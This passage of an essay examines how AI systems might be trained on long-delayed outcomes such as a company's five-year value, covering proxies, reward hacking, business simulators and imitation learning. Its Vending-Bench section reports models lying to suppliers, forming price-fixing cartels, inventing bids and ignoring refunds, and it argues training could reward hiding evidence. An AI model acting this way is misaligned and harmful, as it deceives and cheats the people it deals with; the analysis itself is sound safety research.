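Now suppose that the index scores 99% of plans perfectly, but 1% contain a loophole, such as the cancellation fee, that inflates the score. The amount of inflation follows an exponential distribution with an average of 12.3 standard deviations of true value, and is unrelated to how good the plan is. The correlation between score and true value is still 0.5.

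Among 1,000 plans, about ten have the loophole, and the plan with the highest score is almost always one of them. It ranks first because its score is the most inflated, so its expected true value is only 0.08 standard deviations above average. Nearly all of the gain from choosing the top-scoring plan is lost, and searching a million plans wouldn't recover it. If the chance of very large errors falls more slowly than in an exponential distribution, even the remaining gain shrinks towards zero as the search grows.

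The investor can't tell from the correlation which of these two situations applies. A small test wouldn't settle it either. If the investor picked 50 of the plans at random and waited for their results, there would be a 60% chance that none of them had the loophole, in which case the proxy would look perfect.

The Netflix evidence mostly covers mild selection. Each experiment had five or six variants, and the best of five scores only about 1.16 standard deviations above average, a level at which extreme errors matter much less. But Zhang and colleagues found that the differences between their index and the 63-day measurements had fatter tails than a normal distribution, so extreme errors could become a problem under stronger selection. Netflix has since adopted a proxy built from past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company checked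 it on 123 earlier tests and has computed it for 257. People use that proxy to decide which changes to launch, which optimises for it much less strongly than training a model to maximise it would.

Reinforcement learning searches more intensively than an investor who picks from a fixed list, because training can spread a loophole from 1% of plans to most of them. Scoring well on the reward while failing at the real task is called reward hacking, and people do it too. An expert in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a team that finds that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise activity at 7 days, but it no longer predicts activity at 60.

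A well-built proxy can withstand more optimisation than a poorly built one. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares rules for deciding which customers a company should target. After the first month, a surrogate index estimated the effect on 18-month revenue about as well as the real figures did. A rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. A rule that maximised the index had similar results to one based on real 18-month revenue, although this comparison had little statistical power. Choosing which customers to target also leaves much less room for loopholes than running the whole company.

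### Checking the proxy takes five years

A proxy stays useful only if somebody keeps comparing it with real outcomes. The experts at the workshop agreed that even a few long experiments can show whether an index works. They also warned that an index that works for one kind of change may be very misleading for another, and that it can go out of date as the changes evolve.

Checking a proxy takes far fewer companies than learning without one. Suppose the index promises that the best plan is worth 1.62 standard deviations more than an ordinary plan. By the estimate used earlier for the longer guarantee, the investor needs only

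16 / 1.62² ≈ 6

companies with the plan and six without it to find out whether there is a gain of that size. The investor should use the plans that the system currently prefers, because a random sample would probably miss the loopholes that the system has found.

Sigerson and colleagues note that learning the index from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, so an index made of ten early measurements would need at least ten five-year experiments. Researchers can instead learn the index from ordinary business records, but hidden causes affect those records. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on such records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect of advertising, and some predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

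Each check takes five years, even if it involves only a few companies. If the investor updates the AI system every month, the system will have gone through 60 updates before the first result arrives, and that result will apply to the plans the system preferred at the start. Starting a new check every year would bring results more often, but each result would still apply to plans from five years earlier.

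Athey and colleagues suggest testing an index on outcomes that arrive partway through, which can catch some problems sooner. An index based on first-month sales could be tested against sales after a year, which would expose both the discount and the cancellation fee soon after the customers left. The test would miss damage that takes longer to appear. Facebook's ranking change, for example, looked good after a month and bad after two years, and a company that neglects its suppliers or staff might look healthy for even longer.

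The check of a proxy against the later outcome may also never be finished. Since 1992, the FDA has had an accelerated pathway for approving drugs based on proxies, which requires companies to confirm the benefit in later trials. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, these trials are often late. Nearly half of the uses approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. An investor whose companies all have excellent first-year figures would have a similar reason to put off an expensive five-year test.

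## Can a simulator compress years into hours?

A simulator could run the five-year test in hours. It is a computer program that takes an AI system's decisions and calculates how customers, staff and competitors would respond over the five years, without waiting for those years to pass. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero learned from simulated games, and the investor could try the same with simulated companies.

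*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software start-up over 500 days. The best run by Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 cost $265 in usage fees. At that rate, simulating five years would cost about $970, and doing so for 1,000 companies would cost just under $1 million instead of $1 billion.

### What a simulator gives back

Suppose a simulator can run five years of a company's life in ten hours. The investor could run 1,000 simulated companies at once and update the model when they finish. The 48 updates that would take 240 years with real companies would take 20 days. Results also wouldn't go out of date between rounds, because the simulated world keeps the same rules until the developer changes them.

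A simulator also allows resets. If a simulated company fails after raising its prices in March 2027, the developer can return to that month and try a different price.

Two simulated companies can even have the same luck. CEO-Bench draws different kinds of chance event from separate streams of random numbers, so market research, for example, always uncovers new customer groups in the same order. Detecting the effect of a longer guarantee took 40,000 real companies in each group. If two simulated companies with the same luck had final values with a correlation of 0.99, the developer would need only

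16 × (1 − 0.99) / 0.02² = 400 pairs.

The correlation would often be lower, because a small difference in one decision can lead to different decisions later.

Finally, the developer can look up facts that the AI manager can't see. CEO-Bench hides from the manager how well each advertising channel works on each group of customers, but Chen and colleagues could measure how much of its advertising money each model spent on the best channel. A developer could turn such a measurement into an immediate reward, so the system could learn about advertising without waiting for the final result.

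### If simulated customers never leave

These advantages matter little unless the simulator's rules match reality in the situations that the trained policy's actions will lead to.

Suppose the investor builds a simulator from the records of companies that charged between $90 and $110 a month. Each had 500 customers, whatever its price, so the simulated customers never leave because of a price rise. In reality, a company loses ten customers for every dollar it charges above $110.

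| Monthly price | Simulated revenue | Real revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $110 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| $130 | $65,000 | $39,000 |
| $160 | $80,000 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

The simulator matches every record it was built from. It would also pass a test on new companies that charged between $90 and $110. But an AI system trained in it will raise the price as far as the program allows, because each increase earns a higher reward. This is the same over-optimisation that picked out business plans with a loophole, except that the system can now practise using the loophole thousands of times.

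### Running a start-up for 500 days

In CEO-Bench, an AI model manages NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The model's score is the company's cash on day 500, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

The model gets one turn per simulated week and can take any number of steps in it. It writes programs that use 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. It can also read simulated social media posts and search a database of 19 tables, which cover things like payments, cancellations and support requests. At the start of each week, the model loses its record of earlier steps and keeps only its instructions and a file of its own notes.

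Customers fall into 26 groups, and each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden standard of quality that rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product meets their standard at the price offered, and cancel on a billing day if no plan meets it.

Delays come from the way these rules connect. Suppose the manager cuts spending on customer support. The company has more cash the same day, but unsolved problems pile up and the product seems worse to the customers affected. They stay until their next bill and then cancel. Their cancellations damage the company's reputation, including among related groups of customers, and the same advertising budget then attracts fewer people. The program also smooths each customer's satisfaction over time:

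S(t) = λ × S(t − 1) + (1 − λ) × [Q(t) − Q_req(t)].

Here Q is the quality the customer perceives, Q_req is the quality they expect at that price, and λ sets how slowly satisfaction changes. If λ were 0.9, half of a sudden drop in quality would take about a week to show up in S.

Other effects take longer. Research projects finish after a random delay and bring random benefits. Competitors launch better products from time to time, which raises customers' standards. They can also copy between 20% and 50% of the company's general improvements, but are slower to copy features designed for one group of customers. The economy goes through booms and slumps, and the manager sees the figures late.

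### A simple program beat every model

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each. They first released results in June 2026 and later added newer models. The table shows some of the results.

| Manager | Cash at the end of its best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | $15.76 million | Not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
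| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |

The other eleven models also finished below the $1 million they started with, and four of them went bankrupt in every run. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a perfect manager could make $2.2 billion.

The rule-based program keeps its prices fixed, concentrates on one group of customers and adjusts little except computing capacity and support spending. Its win is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues chose it from 24 versions after trying them all on the same random seed used to test the models. It also looks up the best advertising channel in a simulator table that the models had no access to.

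The scores in the table are also the best of three attempts, so they overstate how reliable the models are. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $11 million in one attempt and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through its best attempt, then lost nearly all of it.

Three of the weaker models spent less on the best advertising channels than they would have by choosing at random, and their forecasts of cash four weeks ahead were much less accurate than those of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. In a 50-day version of the simulation, every model tested finished with less money than it started with. But spending early can be sensible, since Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30 of its best full run.

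Two of the three most profitable runs ended with no customers. Opus 4.8 lost its last customer around the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. The score counts only cash on day 500, so a customer who would pay for another five years adds nothing to it. A system trained on this score might learn to manage companies in a way that leaves them with cash but no customers.

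### A vending machine and a football season

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had already put models in charge of a simpler business. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, simulates a single vending machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and announced after about 18 simulated days that the business had closed. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, and the model sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges.

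Its successor covers a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the average final balance over five runs, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. In late July 2026, the Japanese technology site TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 started with $500 and led with an average of $11,182.

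A good score in one simulated business doesn't guarantee a good score in another. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 held the record on Vending-Bench 2, ahead of Fable 5. In CEO-Bench, Opus 4.7's best run ended with about $71,000, compared with more than $12 million for Fable 5. If skill transfers this poorly between two simulators, a developer can't assume that it will transfer to a real company.

KellyBench takes its results from history instead of calculating them. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had models bet on every matchday of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, using real bookmakers' odds. The models received decades of earlier match results and wrote their own programs to predict the next ones. The reward after each matchday is

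r(t) = log[W(t + 1) / W(t)],

where W is the money the model has left. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the model's total growth over the season, so the model gets frequent feedback that agrees exactly with the final result.

All five models lost money on average. GPT-5.4 did best, losing 7.9%, and Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6%. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. The task is hard because the bookmakers' margin alone costs an unskilled bettor about 5% of each stake. But most models had tested their strategies on past seasons, and these tests often showed a profit that disappeared when the models began to bet.

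One reason was that the new season contained situations missing from the records. Luton Town had just returned to the top division for the first time since 1992, so the league data contained none of its matches. One model placed no bets on Luton because of this gap, but still bet on two other promoted teams. In most runs, the model never fully adapted its predictions as results came in. Runs that fully adapted lost 11.1% on average and runs that never adapted lost 70.0%, but the stronger models were also the ones that adapted.

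Replaying history provides only one version of each season, and a model may already know how it ended. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of a match between Burnley and Manchester City, though it then followed its prediction program as instructed. Replay also works only when the system's actions don't change events. A small bet doesn't affect a football match, but a price rise changes what customers do, and no archive records how they would have responded.

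| Simulator | Length of a run | Leading score reported | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | $12.6 million from $1 million, in the best of three runs | Testing only |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One year | $11,182 from $500, on average (July 2026) | Testing only |
| KellyBench | One football season | A 7.9% loss, on average (April 2026) | Testing; it also offers three earlier seasons for training |

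Researchers have built many more such tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulators of online shops, a supermarket and competing vending machines. In *YC-Bench*, another simulated start-up, only 3 of 12 models consistently finished with more than their starting capital, and failing to spot dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. All these results show how well models manage simulated businesses without training in them, but not how much training would help or whether the skill would carry over to real businesses.

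### Known rules and guessed rules

Simulation works best where the rules are already known. Engineers can calculate how a steel beam bends under a load, and they have measured how fast steel rusts, so a program can simulate fifty years of a bridge's life in seconds. If the beam loses 0.05 mm of steel a year and the simulator's figure is 10% too low, the error after fifty years is a quarter of a millimetre. A slightly thicker beam makes up for that.

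Engineers can simulate how fast steel rusts because people left steel outdoors for years and measured the rust. A new alloy would need its own tests before anyone could simulate it with confidence.

Small errors compound when a simulator models a growing company. If the simulated company grows by 3% a month and the real one by 2%, the simulated company will be about 80% too large after five years. Errors compound in simulations of some physical systems too, but in business even the equations are uncertain. Drug development falls between physics and business, because the chemistry is well understood but nobody could explain why the heart drugs caused extra deaths.

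CEO-Bench takes many of its rules from economics and psychology, such as the rule that customers expect more from an expensive product. But Chen and colleagues don't report testing its customers against the records of real ones. They also had to reduce the product to a single measure of quality, and left out security, fundraising and legal compliance. Some of their choices matter a great deal, since the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they removed the competitors. Nobody knows what share of a real company's improvements its competitors will copy, so a system trained with the wrong figure might invest far too much or too little in research.

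Developers could also have language models play the customers and suppliers. These models can reply to proposals that no programmer foresaw, but they introduce their own errors. According to Chen and colleagues, a supplier played by a language model in Vending-Bench can reward a manager for unrealistic promises. A system trained against that supplier would learn to promise more, even though a real supplier would ask for payment.

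Companies can correct a simulator by comparing it with a real business. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money, and employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes well below cost. By that August, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines run by AI systems (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025), and it used what it learned from real businesses to design Vending-Bench 2. A real shop can reveal a mistake such as selling below cost within weeks. But a simulator that covers five years of a company's life also has to get the fourth and fifth years right, and the evidence for those years comes either from old records, where failures are missing and causes are hidden, or from waiting another five years.

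Engineers who train robots in simulation often vary the friction and weights at random, so that the robot can't rely on any one guess about them. Varying the simulation may not be enough for the company that raises its prices. Suppose customers never leave in half of the simulations and behave realistically in the other half. A price of $1,000 earns an average of $250,000 a month, while $110, the best price in reality, earns $55,000. Training for the highest average would therefore still choose $1,000, although training for the worst case would choose $110. A system could also learn to raise prices gradually and stop when customers leave, which would work in reality too. But both remedies depend on the developer having thought to include customers who leave.

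### Cartels, invented quotes and missing refunds

Simulated businesses have also shown how models behave when instructed to make as much money as possible. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines and can email each other. During a round in July 2026, the models were all paying $1.50 per bottled drink. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

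Breaking a price agreement can be profitable. Suppose three machines compete for 300 bottle sales a day, and customers always choose the cheapest. If all three charge the agreed $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If one drops to $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15, it sells all 300 and makes $192. GPT-5.6 Sol won the round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier group of models in more detail. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

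Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". In other simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, although Andon Labs found that this didn't fully explain the difference in cartel formation.

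Newer models have done similar things. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds while setting its record.

These results come from few runs and don't show that the models would behave the same way in a real business. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, so the tests may exaggerate how badly it would treat real people. But it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than misconduct that does the most harm, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

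Misconduct and profit didn't always go together either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less. But Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and finished behind it in the Arena, and GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5 there without joining any cartels.

### What an accurate simulator would reward

The models in these tests didn't learn their tactics from the tests, because nobody updated their weights on the results. Training would update the weights, and if companies that fix prices finish with more money on average, each update would make price-fixing more likely.

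A more accurate simulator doesn't solve this problem. It makes the system less likely to learn tactics that fail in reality, such as charging $1,000 a month, but the system can still learn harmful tactics that are profitable in reality, such as forming a cartel that nobody discovers.

The developer could add fines. Suppose a cartel earns an extra $2,000 a year, and there is a 10% chance that the authorities discover it and fine the company $30,000. The expected gain is then

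2,000 − 0.1 × 30,000 = −$1,000,

so training discourages cartels. But if the system finds a way to halve the chance of discovery, the expected gain becomes $500, and training rewards it for fixing prices and hiding the evidence. The fine also has to arrive before the simulation ends. If investigations take three years, a one-year simulation will never include one.

With process-based feedback, a supervisor could reject a cartel as soon as the system proposed it. Other plans are harder to recognise. Selling goods cheaply to a competitor looks generous at first, and its purpose becomes clear only when the competitor can no longer buy from anyone else. Training on results from the fifth year can reward such a plan even if no supervisor understood it. A good simulator therefore brings back both the benefits and the main hazard of long-term outcome-based training, regardless of how it affects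 how far ahead the system's own goals extend.

The investor could keep the simulator out of training and use it only to check plans that human managers already understand, as engineers check a bridge design before building it. This would give the AI system much less opportunity to exploit the simulator's mistakes and no practice at hiding things. But the system would need another way to learn how to run a company.

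## Can systems learn long-term work from human examples and shorter tasks?

People learn to run companies by reading about other companies, watching the managers they work for, and spending decades on shorter tasks such as negotiating contracts and hiring staff. No executive has practiced by running thousands of companies, and Jeff Bezos had never led a large company before he founded Amazon. So humans, at least, can learn to run a company without seeing large numbers of results that each take five years to arrive.

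The comparison leaves out selection. Boards choose chief executives from many candidates by their earlier results, and investors stop funding founders who keep failing. Thousands of careers therefore contribute to finding one good executive. But a board can only choose among people who already have some skill, and none of them developed that skill through thousands of long trials.

### Ngo's case for transfer

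In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two ways of building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers train a system specifically for each task it will do, as they did with chess programs. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from some tasks and can then do others with little or no further training. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict text and could then translate sentences and answer questions.

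Ngo expects the task-based approach to work well where training data are plentiful, but not for the job of a chief executive. An executive sets strategy, hires people and gives speeches, and doing any of these well depends on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors, the government, and how all of them will change over many years. Ngo thinks this context is too broad to simulate, and that there are far too few chief executives to supply enough data for reinforcement learning. He doesn't claim that direct training is impossible, but he expects systems that generalise to be able to do the job long before anyone manages to train a system on it directly.

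Such a system would practise on tasks with plenty of data, even if they looked nothing like running a company. It might learn to follow instructions in a simulated world and pick up general skills in planning and learning that it could quickly adapt to a real business. Ngo compares this to human evolution. Our ancestors lived without companies, but people today can run companies after fairly little training.

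Ngo therefore agrees that developers can't get enough data from the job itself, but he doesn't conclude that AI systems will be bad at it. He disagrees with Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services that could together do almost any task, including developing new services. Ngo doubts that developers will cover broad jobs with separate services before a single system can generalise to them.

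The CEO-Bench results provide some support for Ngo, because a few models made large profits without any reported training in that simulator. But most of the models lost money, so general skill didn't transfer reliably.

### Copying experts, and how mistakes compound

Systems can also learn skills from human examples through imitation learning, which trains them to reproduce what experts did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the developer collects records of the situations experts faced and the actions they took, then trains the system to predict the action from the situation. This training needs no reward, so the system can learn from a hiring decision the day after a manager makes it, without waiting to see how the hire turns out.

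The classic problem with learning from human examples is that small mistakes can lead to situations that no expert got into. Suppose an AI manager pays suppliers slightly late. After a few months, its company owes more than any of the expert managers' companies ever did. The experts' records contain no examples of how to recover from this, so the system is likely to make more mistakes.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the traditional guarantee. Suppose an episode has H decisions, each worth up to 1 point, and that the imitator differs from the expert on an average share ε of the decisions in situations that the expert gets into. The imitator then scores at most about

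εH²

points less than the expert. One factor of H appears because a mistake can happen at any of the H decisions. The other appears because one mistake can ruin every decision after it. If mistakes had no lasting effects, the loss would be at most εH.

With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, εH is 1 point out of 1,000. But εH² is 1,000 points, the maximum possible loss, so the εH² bound guarantees nothing.

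This can actually happen. An imitator that always gets the first decision wrong and would copy the other 999 perfectly also has an average error of 0.001. If the first decision is a lease that bankrupts the company, the imitator loses everything. The loss is smaller if the mistakes are spread out. An imitator with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at every decision would lose about 37% of the points on average, even if every mistake bankrupted the company.

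One method for dealing with this, DAgger, lets the learner act and has an expert state what they would have done in each situation the learner reaches. The learner then trains on these corrections. The loss grows with H instead of H², as long as the expert could recover from any single mistake with little further loss. Human managers could correct an AI manager this way without waiting for the company's final value. But the system would reach fourth-year situations only in the fourth year, and somebody would have to review thousands of decisions at every company.

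### A more optimistic bound

Foster and colleagues found that ordinary behaviour cloning can do much better than the traditional guarantee suggests. Their analysis applies to training that minimises the logarithmic loss,

−Σ log π(a | s), summed over all the decisions in the records,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the imitator gives to the expert's action a in situation s. Developers already use this loss when they train language models to predict text. Adding up the logarithms is the same as scoring the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions. An imitator that always gets the first decision wrong therefore does badly on every record, however well it copies the rest.

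For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that the imitator's loss is at most of the order of

R × ln|Π| / n.

Here R is the highest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the system could learn, and n is the number of expert records. H doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose a company's final result is scored from 0 to 1, and the system chooses among a million policies using records of 1,000 companies. The bound is then about 0.014, leaving out a constant, whether each company made 100 decisions or 12,500.

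Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and varied the length of the episodes. With the same number of records, the imitators didn't fall further behind their experts in longer episodes. But the experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, and the imitators learned from complete records of the experts' behaviour.

The conditions are harder to meet with human managers. The expert's rule has to be among the policies the system can learn, and it can use only information that the system also has. The second condition fails if a founder acted on a phone call that nobody recorded. The system also has to use shared weights for all its decisions, so that what it learns from one helps with others. If it needed a separate rule for each of 12,500 decisions, the bound would be 12,500 times as high, which is too high to guarantee anything.

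The total reward must also stay within a fixed range as the horizon grows. If each decision can earn up to 1 point, R equals H, so the loss can grow in proportion to the horizon, though not to its square. If the expert also acts partly at random, the loss can grow with the square of the horizon unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

A million is also far fewer policies than a neural network can represent. If a network has a billion weights of 16 bits each, ln|Π| is about 11 billion, so the bound would require billions of company records. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than such bounds suggest, especially after pre-training. Still, the result shows only that a long horizon need not make imitation harder, not that 1,000 companies would be enough.

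### What a founder's records leave out

The ideal training record would contain every thought, word, email and action of a successful founder over several years. A developer could train a system to imitate the founder, or add rewards when the company raised money, sales jumped or a new employee did well. The developer could also include the record in pre-training, with notes on where the founder acted unwisely or dishonestly and what a better founder would have done.

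If such a record contained 20,000 words a day for five years, it would have about 33 million tokens. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, that is about 100 million bits, whereas a success-or-failure result provides at most one. Most of those bits would be about wording and routine business, but if even one in 10,000 were useful, the record would provide 10,000 useful bits.

Nobody has a complete record of a founder's thinking, because founders can't write down every thought, and many of their thoughts aren't in words. Companies do keep emails, minutes and contracts, and some founders keep diaries. But suppose a founder rejects an offer for the company because the buyer seemed nervous at dinner, and writes in the email only that she isn't interested. A system trained on that email may learn to reject offers at that price.

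Developers could collect better records by selling AI advisers to executives. Executives would discuss their problems and options with the adviser, which would record their decisions, and developers could use these records to train a later system to make the decisions itself. Complete records of long projects would take years to collect, but developers could start training on the early decisions immediately. Executives would also have to explain their decisions honestly, and people don't always know why they decided something.

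### Copying people who had poor feedback

Complete records would still be of limited use if the experts had never learned which decisions were good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when people can trust expert intuition. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgment, and Klein had studied the skill of people such as firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must have regular signs of what will happen, and the expert needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

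Chess players and firefighters largely meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that also lists people who select job candidates among the experts who perform poorly. This is worrying for anyone who wants to train AI systems to copy executives, since hiring is one of an executive's main tasks.

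The delay that makes it hard to train an AI system on five-year results also makes it hard for people to learn from those results. An executive finds out within hours whether a negotiation succeeded and can practise hundreds of times, but a forty-year career has room for only eight five-year strategies, one after another. An AI system that copied a good executive would probably learn to negotiate well, but the habits it learned for choosing strategies may have little value.

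Training a system on only the most successful executives is of limited help, because some of them may have been lucky. If each strategy had a 50% chance of success, about 145 out of 1,000 executives with no strategic skill would still succeed with at least six of their eight strategies. A system trained on those executives would learn to imitate decisions that had worked by chance.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so a developer can't identify executives' good decisions by asking which ones they were sure about.

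### Doing better than the people copied

The guarantees for imitation compare the system only with the expert, and Foster and colleagues don't assume that the expert is any good. But an imitator can do better than each of the people it learned from, because their mistakes can cancel out. If three managers each make the right choice 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a system that follows the majority is right about 78% of the time.

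This fails when managers share a mistake. If each has a 30% chance of being right because they all tend to overrate large customers, the majority is right 22% of the time. Shared mistakes are likely where feedback is poor, since managers then learn more from each other's opinions than from results.

An AI system could also have advantages that don't depend on better judgment. It could read every contract, answer customers at night and remember what it promised a supplier three years ago. A company run this way might do better than its competitors even if its strategy were only average.

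To find better strategies than human experts use, the system needs information those experts lack. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself, with a reward for each win. An AI manager that started from human examples could improve in a similar way. It would need far fewer companies to learn from than one that started with no skill, but it would still have to wait for their results or rely on a proxy or simulator.

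### How METR measures long tasks

Ngo's prediction also depends on whether skill from short tasks carries over to longer ones. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. It doesn't mean the number of decisions in the task, the delay before an outcome arrives, or the time the model itself works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

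METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version with 228 tasks. People typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid timing and used an expert's value instead. The model then makes several attempts at each task, and a program scores them.

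METR next fits a curve for each model:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's overall ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the values of t at which p = 0.5 and p = 0.8.

GPT-4 (2023) had a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data file in October 2026, gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These figures are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The 80% time horizon is much shorter, at about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6.

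Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better logical reasoning, tool use and adaptation to mistakes. Ngo expected general skills like these to transfer. But the growth doesn't prove that training on short tasks was enough, because companies have also been training their models on longer ones.

### Why the measurements stop at about 16 hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns, in a notice added in May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. The best models could complete most of the tasks, so few hard ones remained to show where they began to fail. The results had also become more sensitive to how METR analysed them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%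 and affected older models less.

Testing longer tasks takes more skilled human work. Four people each attempting a 16-hour task work 64 hours in total. If a task took one person five years of full-time work, or about 10,000 hours, four attempts would take 20 person-years. Even working at the same time, the four people would need five years to finish, and METR would still have to test the models. Measuring long-term skill directly is therefore slow for the same reason as training it, because the tasks themselves take years.

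METR has since added tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of newer models on work related to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at programming. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

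### From sixteen hours to five years

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that models' time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, going from 12 hours to 10,000 hours (about five years of work) would take 9.7 doublings, or about three and a half years. If the trend continued from the release of Opus 4.6, a model would complete half of five-year software tasks by the summer of 2029.

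Existing measurements provide little support for predicting that far ahead. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how hard it will be to go from 1,000 hours to 10,000.

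The shape of the curve matters even more. Ord suggests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a model may instead have a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. The table compares this with METR's type of curve for a model like Opus 4.6, using a 50% time horizon of 12 hours for both.

| Time a person would need | Chance of success on METR's type of curve | Chance of success with a constant risk of failure |
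|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours (one month) | 18% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 hours (five years) | 1.8% | About 1 in 10²⁵¹ |

METR's curve fits this model better at 70 minutes, but that is little evidence of how well it fits at 10,000 hours. Neither figure in the last row was measured.

Even a reliable time horizon of 10,000 hours wouldn't show that a model could run a company for five years. METR measures a task's length by how much work it takes, not by how long its results take to arrive. The tasks have clear goals, and a program can score nearly all of them as soon as the model finishes. A programmer who spends five years on a huge piece of software sees test results every day, but a manager may wait three years to find out whether a new product was a mistake.

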